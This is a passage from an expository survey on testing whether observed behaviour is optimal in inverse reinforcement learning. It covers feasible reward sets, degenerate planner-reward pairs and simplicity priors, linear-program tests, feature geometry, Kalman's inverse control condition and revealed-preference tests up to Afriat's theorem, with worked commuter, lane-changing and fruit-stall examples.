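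Amin and Singh use several environments to identify rewards, not to test optimality. The experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, and the reward depends only on the state. If the agent behaves optimally in every environment and its reward is not constant, the number of experiments needed to find the reward (up to scale and an added constant) grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Some of these experiments test whether the agent prefers to stay in one state or move to another. An agent that chose state A over B, B over C and C over A could be optimal only if it valued all three equally.

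A known payment can refute optimality even when ties are allowed. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh consider a person who maximises the sum of her own fixed reward and a known reward that varies by task. If her own reward were the same for every option, she would have to behave optimally for the known reward alone, so a constant reward no longer fits all behaviour. Suppose somebody offers to pay the commuter to take the back road, and she accepts a payment worth two minutes to her but refuses one worth five. The first choice means she prefers the motorway by at most two minutes, and the second means she prefers it by at least five. No reward fits both choices, but the analyst can only show this by knowing what the payments are worth to her.

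Under the soft model, a reward cannot fit any behaviour simply by making actions tie, because the action probabilities show how strongly the demonstrator prefers one action to another. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the formula of Cao and colleagues once for each of two environments and set the two rewards equal. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns, the values of the states in each environment. They show that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank $2n-1$.

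The same equations also provide a test. Their rank can never exceed $2n-1$, because adding a constant to the reward does not change behaviour, so at least $nk-2n+1$ conditions involve only the two policies. If the policies violate any of these conditions, no shared reward exists. With ten states and three actions, there are at least 11 such conditions. In the traffic example, the log-odds of taking the motorway must lie on a straight line when plotted against $q$. If the commuter takes it on 70 per cent of mornings in the first year and 60 per cent in the second, the figure for the third must be 28 per cent. A clearly different figure would rule out the soft model with a constant $\beta$ for every reward of this kind.

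Behaviour that cannot identify a reward may still refute one. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything else, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. But the matrix then has lower rank, so the policies must satisfy more conditions, and a test has more chances to reject.

### Restrictions on the reward class

Each restriction that makes a test possible commits the analyst to a belief about the person.

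| Restriction | Explanations it removes | What the analyst must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on states only | Liking an action for its own sake | She cares where she is, not how she moves |
| A few known features | Action-matching, unless the features can reproduce it | The list contains everything that matters to her |
| Known signs | Tastes that run the wrong way | For example, that she does not enjoy longer drives |
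| Strict optimality | Trivial rewards and other ties | She was never indifferent between her action and an alternative |
| One reward across tasks | A separate reward for each task | Her tastes did not change between tasks |

Suppose a driver on a two-lane road changes lanes at every opportunity. If she is acting optimally and her reward depends only on which lane she is in, leaving the left lane implies that the right is at least as good, and leaving the right lane implies the reverse. The two lanes must then have equal reward, so an analyst who assumes that their rewards differ will conclude that she is not optimal. If she in fact enjoys changing lanes, the analyst's mistake was to assume that reward depends only on the state and not on the action.

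The rejection of the ring-road commuter depended on several restrictions together. Her reward is $w_1$ times the minutes plus $w_2$ times the number of jams. If the weights can have any sign, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$ make the ring road optimal, because she then likes long drives. If neither weight can be positive, the comparison with the motorway forces $w_1$ to be zero, and the comparison with the back road then forces $w_2$ to be zero, leaving only the trivial reward. The feasible set becomes empty only when the analyst also fixes $w_1$ at $-1$, which assumes that she minds the time.

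As Rolland and colleagues note, using fewer features makes the reward easier to identify but may leave out something the demonstrator cares about. Assuming that several tasks or several people share one reward carries a similar risk. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share a reward but plan over different horizons, and proves that a condition on their policies guarantees a feasible reward of the required kind. Without such a condition, an analyst cannot assume that such a reward exists.

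Choosing a sensible reward from the feasible set does not test whether the set contains one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) recognises that constant rewards always belong to the set, and looks for a more meaningful member by favouring rewards that are zero in most states and make the observed policy beat the alternatives by a wide margin. If the procedure returns zero everywhere, perhaps only constant rewards fit, or the penalty on non-zero entries may have been too heavy, because the margin and the penalty both grow in proportion to the reward. A numerical test of a restricted class has to distinguish these two cases.

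### When the planner is unknown too

All these tests assume that the person optimises, exactly or softly, and search for a reward that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what an observer can infer without that assumption. They write the planner as a function $p$ that maps a reward $R$ to a policy, and call a pair $(p,R)$ compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Their observer already knows the environment and the entire policy, so further observation would add no information.

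Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. They also describe three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs, which anyone can construct from the policy without knowing anything about the person's values.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about a commuter who takes the motorway |
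|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns $\pi$ for any reward | Zero | She wants nothing and follows a routine |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Action-matching | She wants to make exactly the turns she makes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Minus the action-matching reward | She hates exactly the turns she makes, and always makes them |

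The greedy pair is the one that lets every policy pass an unrestricted test of optimality.

Negating both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation gives a more troubling one. If the planner $-p$ is defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the negated pair produces the same policy as the original. If the original explanation is that the commuter wants a short drive and plans well, the negated one is that she wants a long drive and plans as badly as possible, and both predict the same behaviour in every situation.

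This uncertainty can be costly for anyone who acts on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound due to Everitt and colleagues, stated in terms of "regret", which here means the suboptimality gap and not a feeling. For any policy $\pi'$ that an adviser might recommend, and any reward $R$,

$$\mathrm{gap}(R,\pi') + \mathrm{gap}(-R,\pi') = \max_{\pi} V_R^{\pi} - \min_{\pi} V_R^{\pi}.$$

The right-hand side is the difference between the best and the worst policy under $R$, so at least one of the two gaps must be half of it or more. For the reward with the largest such difference, this means no recommendation can guarantee a gap smaller than half the largest possible one. The commuter's three roads average 26, 30 and 33 minutes. Recommending the back road leaves a gap of four minutes if she wants a short drive and three if she wants a long one. These gaps add up to the seven-minute difference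 between the shortest and longest drives.

The ambiguity of IRL is milder when the planner is assumed to be optimal. Amin and Singh divide this ambiguity into a representational part, which comes from the choice of units and is harmless, and an experimental part, which observing the agent in more environments can reduce. In their example, an agent in a maze always heads for a square $x$. It might also value another square $y$, but its behaviour in the original maze cannot show this. Observing it in a maze where $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most four reveals that it sometimes prefers $y$. Because the planner is assumed to be optimal, every feasible reward implies that the agent did the best thing available in the observed mazes. If the planner is unknown, new mazes may not help, and some compatible rewards imply that the agent did the worst thing available.

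### Whether simplicity can settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise this preference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed programming language that outputs a given object. They argue in two stages that preferring simplicity does not single out the right pair.

The first stage is a proof that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair, $(p,R)$. One short instruction applies $p$ to $R$ to produce the policy, and a few more turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as the greedy planner with the action-matching reward. If these instructions take $c$ bits in total, the degenerate pair is at most $c$ bits longer than the simplest pair. Similarly, a pair and its negation differ in length by at most a small constant. The proof requires a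 language in which such instructions are short, which seems reasonable for ordinary languages, although somebody could invent one in which the true pair is a single symbol.

Other measures of simplicity do not help much. If the measure also counts running time, the indifferent planner with zero reward still does well, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity also leaves this pair, and limiting only the planner's complexity leaves the pair with the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex removes all three degenerate pairs, but it should allow mixtures that use one of them in some states and another in other states.

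The second stage is the conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is considerably more complex than the minimum. That pair would have to specify the size of every bias and account for why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias differ between cultures, and one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. Finally, people have searched for a very long time for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour, and they have not found one.

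A reader can accept the proof and reject the conjecture. The degenerate pairs are built from the policy, so their length depends on the shortest program for the policy. Perhaps that program applies the person's actual planner to her actual reward. The degenerate pairs would then contain the actual pair plus extra instructions, and a search that started with the shortest programs would find the actual pair first. This could be true even though human biases are complex, because human behaviour is complex too and only the relative length of its descriptions matters. The original argument may also prove too much. A physicist could describe the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor cannot find the laws of physics.

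Armstrong argues in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her full policy, so they cannot be deduced from the policy alone. One objection is that behaviour also contains a great deal of information. Armstrong replies that "humans are always fully rational" explains all of it and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

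This answer seems to assume the point in dispute. The fully rational explanation still has to specify which action the person wants in every state. If the shortest way to do that is through her real planner and reward, the explanation is no simpler than one with biases. A pair that contains more information than the policy also need not be longer than the shortest program for the policy, since that program might reveal the pair as well. The two sides disagree about whether a short program could recover the reasonable pair from the policy. Nobody has found one so far, which is some evidence for Armstrong's side, but nobody can settle the question by measuring Kolmogorov complexity, because no general procedure computes it.

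The negated pair remains a problem even if the conjecture is false. If a pair is ten bits shorter than its negation, a simplicity prior that halves the probability for each additional bit would favour it by about 1,000 to 1. But which of the two is shorter depends on the programming language. A program that minimises a commuter's travel time need not be longer than one that maximises minus the travel time, yet an observer who took the function in the minimising program to be her reward would conclude that she likes long drives. More data could not correct the mistake, because both programs predict the same driving.

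### Normative assumptions

Narrowing down the planner-reward pairs compatible with the behaviour requires assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". Exact optimality and noisy rationality are both examples. Treating a person's expressed regret as evidence of a mistake is another, because her words are also behaviour that the observer has to interpret. People often agree about what somebody else wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions.

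A normative assumption can be much simpler than the reward it helps to find. Armstrong suggests that if an AI system already understood human concepts, it might be enough to tell it that a given collection of psychology research is roughly true.

Knowing how a person reaches her decisions can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player holds a full house that only four tens can beat, but her opponent is betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the cards favour her. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. That would show which reward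 she has only if the observer already knew which part of her reasoning represented the chance of winning.

### Passing and failing

A test rejects optimality when every reward in the class gives the person's policy a positive gap. This means she made a mistake if her true reward belongs to the class, but she may have behaved optimally if it does not. A rejection therefore depends on the class, as well as on the environment and discount factor that the analyst assumed. Rolland and colleagues report that empirical work in economics often rejects simple reward functions, and that people turn out to have biases, non-standard preferences or both, but the rejection alone does not show which of these explains the behaviour.

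A pass means that some reward in the class gives a gap of zero. That reward need not be $r^*$, the person's true reward, so a pass alone does not show that she was rational. It would show this if we knew that the class contained only $r^*$, but we would have to learn that from something other than the behaviour being tested.

Widening the class of rewards makes a rejection rarer and more informative. The commuter who returned to the motorway when jams became most frequent fails the test under every strict preference that depends only on the road and the traffic, so a hidden dislike of jams cannot explain her choice. The commuter who takes the back road every day, however, passes once the class allows a large enough penalty for jams, whether she really dislikes them or only overestimates how often they happen.

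## Testing a known policy in a known environment

Optimality is easiest to test when the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the policy's probability of every action in every state. The test is then exact because nothing has to be estimated. A computer can check whether any reward in the class satisfies all the linear inequalities that optimality requires.

### Ng and Russell's inequalities

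In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Their condition relies on a standard fact about Markov decision processes. If a person cannot gain by departing from her policy for one step and then returning to it, she cannot gain by any longer departure either. The analyst therefore needs to check only one alternative action at a time in each state.

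Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a vector $R$ with one entry per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the person follows her policy, and $P_a$ the matrix when she takes action $a$ everywhere. Her values satisfy $V^\pi = R + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, so $V^\pi = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. If she takes $a$ in state $s$ and then returns to her policy, she collects $R(s)$ plus the discounted value of wherever $a$ leads. She collects $R(s)$ whichever action she takes, so it cancels from the comparison. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

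$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \succeq 0,$$

where $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds in every entry. Each entry says that, from one particular state, the policy leads to next states at least as valuable on average as those that $a$ leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this in four lines. Krishnamurthy writes the same inequalities for costs, which reverses the sign.

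If the reward also depends on the action, the immediate rewards no longer cancel, and the condition becomes $r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi \succeq r_a + \gamma P_a V^\pi$, where $r_\pi$ and $r_a$ are the vectors of immediate rewards in each state for following $\pi$ and for taking action $a$. The condition is still linear in the reward.

Analysts often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$, and then the inequalities restrict the weights directly. Brown and Niekum define $\mu^{(s,a)}_\pi$ as the discounted total of each feature that the person can expect if she takes $a$ in $s$ and follows her policy afterwards. For every action $a$ that the policy takes in $s$, and every alternative $b$,

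$$w\cdot\big(\mu^{(s,a)}_\pi - \mu^{(s,b)}_\pi\big) \ge 0.$$

Each inequality restricts the weights to one side of a plane through the origin, and the feasible set contains the weights that satisfy every inequality.

If the policy sometimes takes $a$ and sometimes $b$ in the same state, the inequality holds in both directions, so the two actions must have equal value. The commuter who takes the motorway on 73 per cent of mornings and the back road on the rest passes only if her dislike of a jam is worth exactly 20 minutes. Brown and Niekum point out a problem with an earlier algorithm that measured the remaining uncertainty by the volume of the feasible set. That volume drops to zero as soon as a demonstration contains two actions in one state, even though a plane of weights may still fit. An analyst who checks for an empty set by sampling weights at random would make the same mistake and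 report a rejection.

### The same test as a linear program

The test can also use occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and action. A vector $d$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when its entries are non-negative and, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} p(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a'),$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution over starting states. The left-hand side is how often the person is in $s$. The right-hand side counts the times she starts there and the times she arrives from somewhere else, so the constraint means that she cannot be in a state without having got there. Finding the best policy for a reward $r$ then means maximising $r\cdot d$ subject to these constraints, which is a linear program.

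Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, which bounds the answer from the other side. Here, the dual assigns a number $v(s)$ to each state. Kim and colleagues use the pair to describe the feasible reward set. A policy with occupancy measure $d^\pi$ has a gap of zero under $r$ exactly when some $v$ satisfies

$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \quad\text{for all } s,a,$$

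$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s) = r\cdot d^\pi.$$

The inequalities ensure that $v(s)$ is at least the return any policy could collect from $s$. The left-hand side of the equation is therefore an upper limit on the return of every policy, and the equation requires the demonstrated policy to reach it. Since $d^\pi$ is known, the inequalities and the equation are linear in $r$ and $v$ together, so a solver can search over rewards and values at once.

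This test can disagree with Ng and Russell's inequalities about states the person never reaches. If the equation fails, the two sides differ by

$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\Big[v(s) - r(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\Big],$$

so the shortfall of each action counts in proportion to how often she takes it. Suppose the commuter says that if she ever found herself on the ring road, she would turn round and go home. She never does find herself there, so the linear program ignores this part of her policy, whereas Ng and Russell's inequalities would count it as a mistake. The two tests agree if every state has some chance of being the starting state. The linear program is the safer choice when the analyst has only guessed what she would do in states she never visits.

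### Excluding the trivial reward

Every policy passes both tests unless the tester adds a constraint, because a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell looked for a more meaningful reward by maximising the margin between the chosen action and the next best one, with a cap on the size of the rewards and a penalty that favours small ones. A tester can keep the cap and drop the penalty. If the largest total margin over all states is then positive, some non-trivial reward fits. If it is zero, the chosen action ties with another in every state under every feasible reward, though some of those rewards may still rank a third action lower.

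Comparing the demonstrated policy with random behaviour removes this uncertainty. Let $d^u$ be the occupancy measure of a policy that chooses every action with equal probability, and add the constraint

$$r\cdot(d^\pi - d^u) = 1.$$

The constraint excludes a constant reward, which makes the left-hand side zero. It also excludes a reward made only of the bridge bonus and its later deduction, under which all routes tie. Among rewards that rationalise the demonstrated policy, it excludes only those under which all policies tie, apart from differences in scale. If $r$ makes the demonstrated policy optimal and random behaviour does equally well, then random behaviour is optimal too. Because random behaviour can take any action, every action in every state it reaches must be optimal, so all policies tie. Any other reward that rationalises the policy makes the left-hand side positive, and the analyst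 can rescale the reward so that the left-hand side equals one.

The argument relies on the class containing every positive multiple of each of its rewards. The commuter's class does not, because it fixes the weight on minutes at $-1$, but that fixed weight also excludes the trivial reward.

### A driver who always changes lanes

The driver who changes lanes at every opportunity makes a good numerical example because the whole calculation fits on a few lines. There are two states, left and right, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". The discount factor is 0.9, the reward depends only on the lane, and she always switches. Her values are

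$$V_L = R_L + 0.9\,V_R, \qquad V_R = R_R + 0.9\,V_L,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives $V_L - V_R = (R_L - R_R)/1.9$.

Ng and Russell's inequalities require $V_R \ge V_L$ in the left lane and $V_L \ge V_R$ in the right. This confirms that the two lanes must have equal rewards, so no non-trivial reward on lanes makes her driving optimal.

To see how much she loses, suppose that the left lane has a reward of 1 and the right lane 0, and that she is equally likely to start in either.

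| Policy | Starting on the left | Starting on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the left lane and stay there | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Always switch | 5.26 | 4.74 | 5.0 |

The gap is 4.5 in discounted total reward. (On the scale of occupancy measures, which multiplies everything by $1-\gamma$, it is 0.45. Published gaps use both scales, so an analyst who compares them needs to check which.)

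The reward can also depend on the action, with a bonus of $b$ for each switch. With the 0.9 discount, staying in the better left lane for one more step is worth $0.9/1.9$, or about 0.47. Always switching is therefore optimal if $b$ is at least that large, which means the driver enjoys a lane change about half as much as a step in the better lane, or more.

### Measuring how far the policy falls short

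A rejection alone does not show whether the policy is slightly or badly wrong. To find out, the analyst can turn the equation in the linear program into something to minimise:

$$\min_{r,\,v}\;\; (1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,v(s) - r\cdot d^\pi,$$

subject to the same inequalities on $v$, with $r$ in a normalised reward class. For any fixed $r$, the best choice of $v$ makes this expression equal to the suboptimality gap. Minimising over $r$ as well gives the smallest gap, the least that the person could be losing if her true reward is in the class. The problem remains a linear program as long as linear constraints define the class. If the smallest gap is zero, the policy passes. An analyst who assumes optimality within a declared gap instead compares the smallest gap with the declared one.

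For the ring-road commuter, the smallest gap is the seven minutes that the motorway would save her, since raising $c$ above 20 only makes the gap larger. The result is easy to interpret because every reward in the class is in minutes of driving.

Without a normalisation, the smallest gap would always be zero, since dividing a reward by a thousand divides its gap by a thousand. The choice of normalisation can determine whether the smallest gap is zero. The lane-changing driver's gap is 4.5 times the difference between the two rewards, so the smallest gap is 4.5 if the rewards must differ by 1. It is zero if they only have to be non-negative and sum to one, because both can then be 0.5.

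Even a normalisation that excludes the trivial reward can depend on the units. Suppose the analyst of the ring-road commuter penalises both driving time and jams, and lets the two weights vary as long as they are non-negative and sum to one.

| Unit of time | Weights with the smallest gap | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 0 on time, 1 on jams | 0.2 |
| Hours | 0.75 on time, 0.25 on jams | 0.0875 |

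The least damaging explanation depends on the unit of time, even though her behaviour and the roads stay the same. If time is in minutes, the explanation is that she cares only about jams, of which the ring road has 0.2 more per trip than the back road. If time is in hours, it is that she minds a jam as much as 20 minutes of driving. Kim and colleagues likewise note that a declared gap has to change in proportion if the analyst rescales the reward.

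One remedy is to fix the weight of something with an obvious unit, such as minutes or money. Another is to divide the gap by the difference between the best policy and random behaviour, which makes the result independent of units. The lane-changing driver then scores exactly 1 for any unequal rewards, because she does no better than random lane changes, which also earn 5.0 on average.

Some IRL methods measure how far a policy falls short of optimal but don't use the result to test whether it is optimal. For linear features, lecture slides from Brown University (2024) recommend a soft penalty on violated inequalities in case no weights make the policy optimal. The algorithm then returns a reward whether or not such weights exist, so an analyst should check the size of the penalty.

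### The geometry of feature expectations

A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of each feature. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, these expectations determine the policy's return, so the analyst can treat each policy as a point. Suppose a person has three options with feature expectations $A = (4,0)$, $B = (0,4)$ and $C = (1,1)$, and she chooses $C$.

| Weights | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Gap of C |
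|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If she dislikes both features, $C$ is the best choice because it has the least of them in total. If the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, the larger of the first two returns is always at least 2, while $C$ always returns 1. The smallest gap is therefore 1, at $(0.5, 0.5)$. (The normalisation matters here as well. The smallest gap is 1.41 if the squares of the weights must sum to one, and 2 if the larger weight must be 1.)

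Choosing between $A$ and $B$ by a coin toss gives average features of $(2,2)$, which beats $C$ on both features by 1, the same as the smallest gap. By the minimax theorem, when the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the smallest gap always equals the largest amount by which some alternative beats the demonstrated policy on every feature at once. The linear program gives this alternative along with the gap. It is useful evidence for a rejection because anyone who agrees that more of each feature is better can see that the coin toss beats $C$, without knowing the weights.

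Because a person can mix policies, the achievable feature expectations form a convex set, here the triangle with corners $A$, $B$ and $C$. Each choice of weights gives a direction, and the optimal policies are the points of the triangle furthest in that direction. The corner $C$ is furthest only in directions that point down and to the left, towards less of both features. The restriction to non-negative weights excludes those directions.

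Adding a fourth option, $O = (0,0)$, puts $C$ in the interior of the triangle with corners $O$, $A$ and $B$. From $C$, it is possible to move a little in any direction without leaving the triangle, and moving in the direction of the weights increases the return. A policy whose feature expectations lie in the interior of the achievable set is therefore not optimal for any non-zero weights, whatever their signs. If the weights have length one, the smallest gap is the distance to the nearest edge. $C$ is 1 away from each of the two edges that meet at $O$ and 1.41 from the edge between $A$ and $B$, so its smallest gap is 1.

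The achievable set can also be flat. The lane-changing driver's features are her discounted times in the two lanes, which always add up to 10, so the achievable points lie on a line segment from $(0.5, 9.5)$ to $(9.5, 0.5)$. Always switching puts her at the midpoint, $(5,5)$. The only non-zero weights that favour neither end are equal weights, which again give the trivial reward.

The geometry also explains why the test needs features to reject any deterministic policy. In the space of all occupancy measures, every deterministic policy is a corner of the achievable set, so some reward on states and actions makes it the unique optimum. Projecting this set onto a few features puts some of these corners in the interior. With fewer features, more policies tend to fail the test, including policies that are optimal for a reward the features cannot express.

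### An optimal teacher who looks suboptimal

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies what happens when the learner lacks a feature that matters to the teacher. In one example, an agent moves left or right along a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can see only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The optimal policy goes to the right-hand end and then alternates between the last two cells.

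To the learner, this looks like a mistake whatever the middle cell is worth. If the cell is good, the agent should have stayed near it, and if it is bad, an agent that started on the left should have stayed there instead of passing through. The policy that goes to the left-hand end visits the middle cell exactly as often as the agent's policy does, so a learner that copies only what it can see might end up in the two worst cells.

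Haug and colleagues measure the problem by the "teaching risk" $\rho$. They scale the true weights to have length one, and $\rho$ is the length of the part that the learner's features cannot express. They prove that if $\rho$ is above zero, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal for every reward the learner could construct. (The result has to exclude the trivial reward, under which nothing is suboptimal.)

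The proof assumes that the achievable set has a smooth boundary. At each point of a smooth boundary, only one direction of weights makes that point optimal, so a learner that cannot express that direction has no weights that make the point optimal. But in an environment with finitely many states and actions, the achievable set has flat sides and corners, and many weights can make the same corner optimal. Suppose the commuter dislikes each jam as much as 10 minutes of driving, the motorway is therefore her best road, and she takes it. An analyst who records only minutes also finds the motorway best, even though the teaching risk is above zero.

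If she dislikes each jam as much as 30 minutes of driving, the back road is her best choice. The same analyst will reject it because its average time lies between those of the other two roads, so on time alone it is best neither for someone who dislikes driving nor for someone who enjoys it. In finite environments, then, a missing feature can make an optimal person look suboptimal, but it does not always do so.

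Haug and colleagues also limit how suboptimal the teacher can look. If the learner sees some of the features and misses the rest, there are weights of length one on the visible features for which the teacher's gap is at most

$$D\,\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two achievable points. This bound does not need a smooth boundary. Dropping the hidden part of the true weights changes the comparison between any two policies by at most $D\rho$, and the square root comes from rescaling the part that remains.

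However, the bound also depends on units. Suppose a commuter minds a jam as much as 30 minutes of driving. If the analyst assumes she dislikes driving, the analyst sees a gap of four minutes. The bound is 210 minutes if time is measured in minutes, which is useless, but about 0.105 hours, or 6.3 minutes, if time is measured in hours. In any case, the analyst can't compute the bound from behaviour, because $\rho$ depends on the weights of features the analyst does not have.

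### Rewards that allow too much

A policy can pass the test even though every reward that makes it optimal also makes optimal some behaviour the person would never accept. Suppose the commuter is happy to take either the motorway or the back road to work, but insists on driving home by the same road. The state in the evening records that she is at the office, but not which road she took to get there.

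Each of her two acceptable policies passes the test on its own. But if one reward makes both of them optimal, then either road is optimal in the morning and in the evening, so the mixed trips must be optimal too. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives an example with the same structure, taken from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). In that example, two policies are acceptable, the two policies that recombine their actions are not, and no single numerical reward on states and actions separates the two pairs.

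*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that keep to a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. "Always go in the same direction" breaks this rule in the same way as the commuter's insistence on one road. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability also breaks it if the analyst wants a reward for which that is the only optimal policy, because any reward that makes the equal mixture optimal also makes it optimal to play rock every time.

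Abel and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or correctly report that none exists. They wanted to know whether a designer can express a task as a reward, but an analyst who knows some policies that a person would accept and some that she would refuse can also use the algorithms. A negative result does not mean that the person is irrational. In this case, the fault is in the analyst's description of the person's situation, because adding the morning's road to the evening state would allow a reward for matching trips.

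### Kalman's test for a linear controller

Control engineers were testing for optimality decades before IRL had a name. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem for systems that change continuously, such as an aircraft under an autopilot. The state $x$ is a list of numbers that evolves as $\dot{x} = Fx + gu$, where $u$ is a single control, and the controller sets $u = -k^\top x$. The reward class consists of quadratic costs,

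$$\int_0^\infty \big(x^\top Q x + u^2\big)\,dt,$$

in which $Q$ never gives a negative cost to any state. There are infinitely many states, so a finite list of comparisons between actions is not available.

Kalman's condition replaces the list with one inequality for each frequency. Assuming that the control can influence every part of the state, that the controller stabilises the system, and a further technical condition, the controller is optimal for some cost in the class exactly when

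$$\big|1 + k^\top(i\omega I - F)^{-1}g\big| \ge 1 \quad\text{for every frequency } \omega.$$

The quantity on the left is the factor by which feedback reduces the effect of a disturbance at frequency $\omega$. An optimal controller of this kind therefore does not amplify disturbances at any frequency.

A stable controller need not be optimal, as a system with one number as its state shows. Suppose a displacement $x$ grows at a rate equal to its own size without control, and the controller applies $u = -kx$, so that $\dot{x} = x + u$. Any $k$ above 1 brings the displacement back to zero. The squared left-hand side of Kalman's condition is $(\omega^2 + (k-1)^2)/(\omega^2+1)$, which is at least 1 only if $k$ is at least 2. A controller with $k = 1.5$ is therefore stable but optimal for no cost in the class. The standard equation for the optimal controller gives a cost on squared displacement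 of $k^2 - 2k$, which is 3 when $k = 3$ but $-0.75$ when $k = 1.5$. As with option $C$, the behaviour fits only a reward whose sign the analyst has ruled out, here one that treats displacement as a benefit.

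## Testing choices made under changing budgets or constraints

To test a policy, the analyst needs the person's action in every state and the transition probabilities. Economists who study shoppers usually have only a list of prices and what each shopper bought at them. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that such a list is enough to test whether the purchases were optimal under some utility function that increases with the amount of each good. The tests on features in the previous section allow only weighted sums of features.

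### Two visits to a fruit stall

Suppose the commuter stops at a fruit stall. On Monday apples cost 1 a kilo and pears cost 2, and she buys one kilo of apples and two of pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she buys two kilos of apples and one of pears. In vector form, with apples first, she buys $(1,2)$ at prices $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ at prices $(2,1)$.

She spends 5 each day. On Monday, Tuesday's bundle would have cost only 4, leaving money for more fruit, so if she chose optimally, she must strictly prefer Monday's bundle. On Tuesday, Monday's bundle would have cost only 4, so by the same reasoning she must strictly prefer Tuesday's bundle. No increasing utility function can satisfy both conditions.

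With more than two goods, several purchases can be inconsistent as a group even though no two of them conflict. Here the stall also sells plums, and the shopper buys $A=(2,1,0)$, $B=(0,2,1)$ and $C=(1,0,2)$ on three different days.

| Prices of apples, pears, plums | Bought | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2 | A | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2, 2, 1 | B | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 2 | C | 4 | 6 | 5 |

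Over three days, a shopper chose A when B was cheaper, B when C was cheaper, and C when A was cheaper. Any two of these choices are consistent with a single preference ranking, but all three together are not.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out all such cycles. Let $p_i$ be the prices on occasion $i$ and $x_i$ the bundle she bought. Economists call $x_i$ "directly revealed preferred" to $x_j$ if she could have afforded $x_j$ when she bought $x_i$, meaning that $p_i\cdot x_i \ge p_i\cdot x_j$. They call it "revealed preferred" if a chain of such comparisons leads from $x_i$ to $x_j$. GARP requires that whenever $x_i$ is revealed preferred to $x_j$,

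$$p_j\cdot x_j \le p_j\cdot x_i.$$

In other words, when she bought $x_j$, the bundle she likes at least as much must not have been cheaper.

### Afriat's theorem

For a finite list of purchases at positive prices, Afriat's theorem says that the following statements are equivalent:

1. Some increasing utility function makes every purchase the best one she could afford.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
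3. There are numbers $u_i$ and $\lambda_i > 0$ such that, for every pair of purchases, $u_j \le u_i + \lambda_i\, p_i\cdot(x_j - x_i)$.
4. Some increasing, continuous and concave utility function makes every purchase the best one she could afford.

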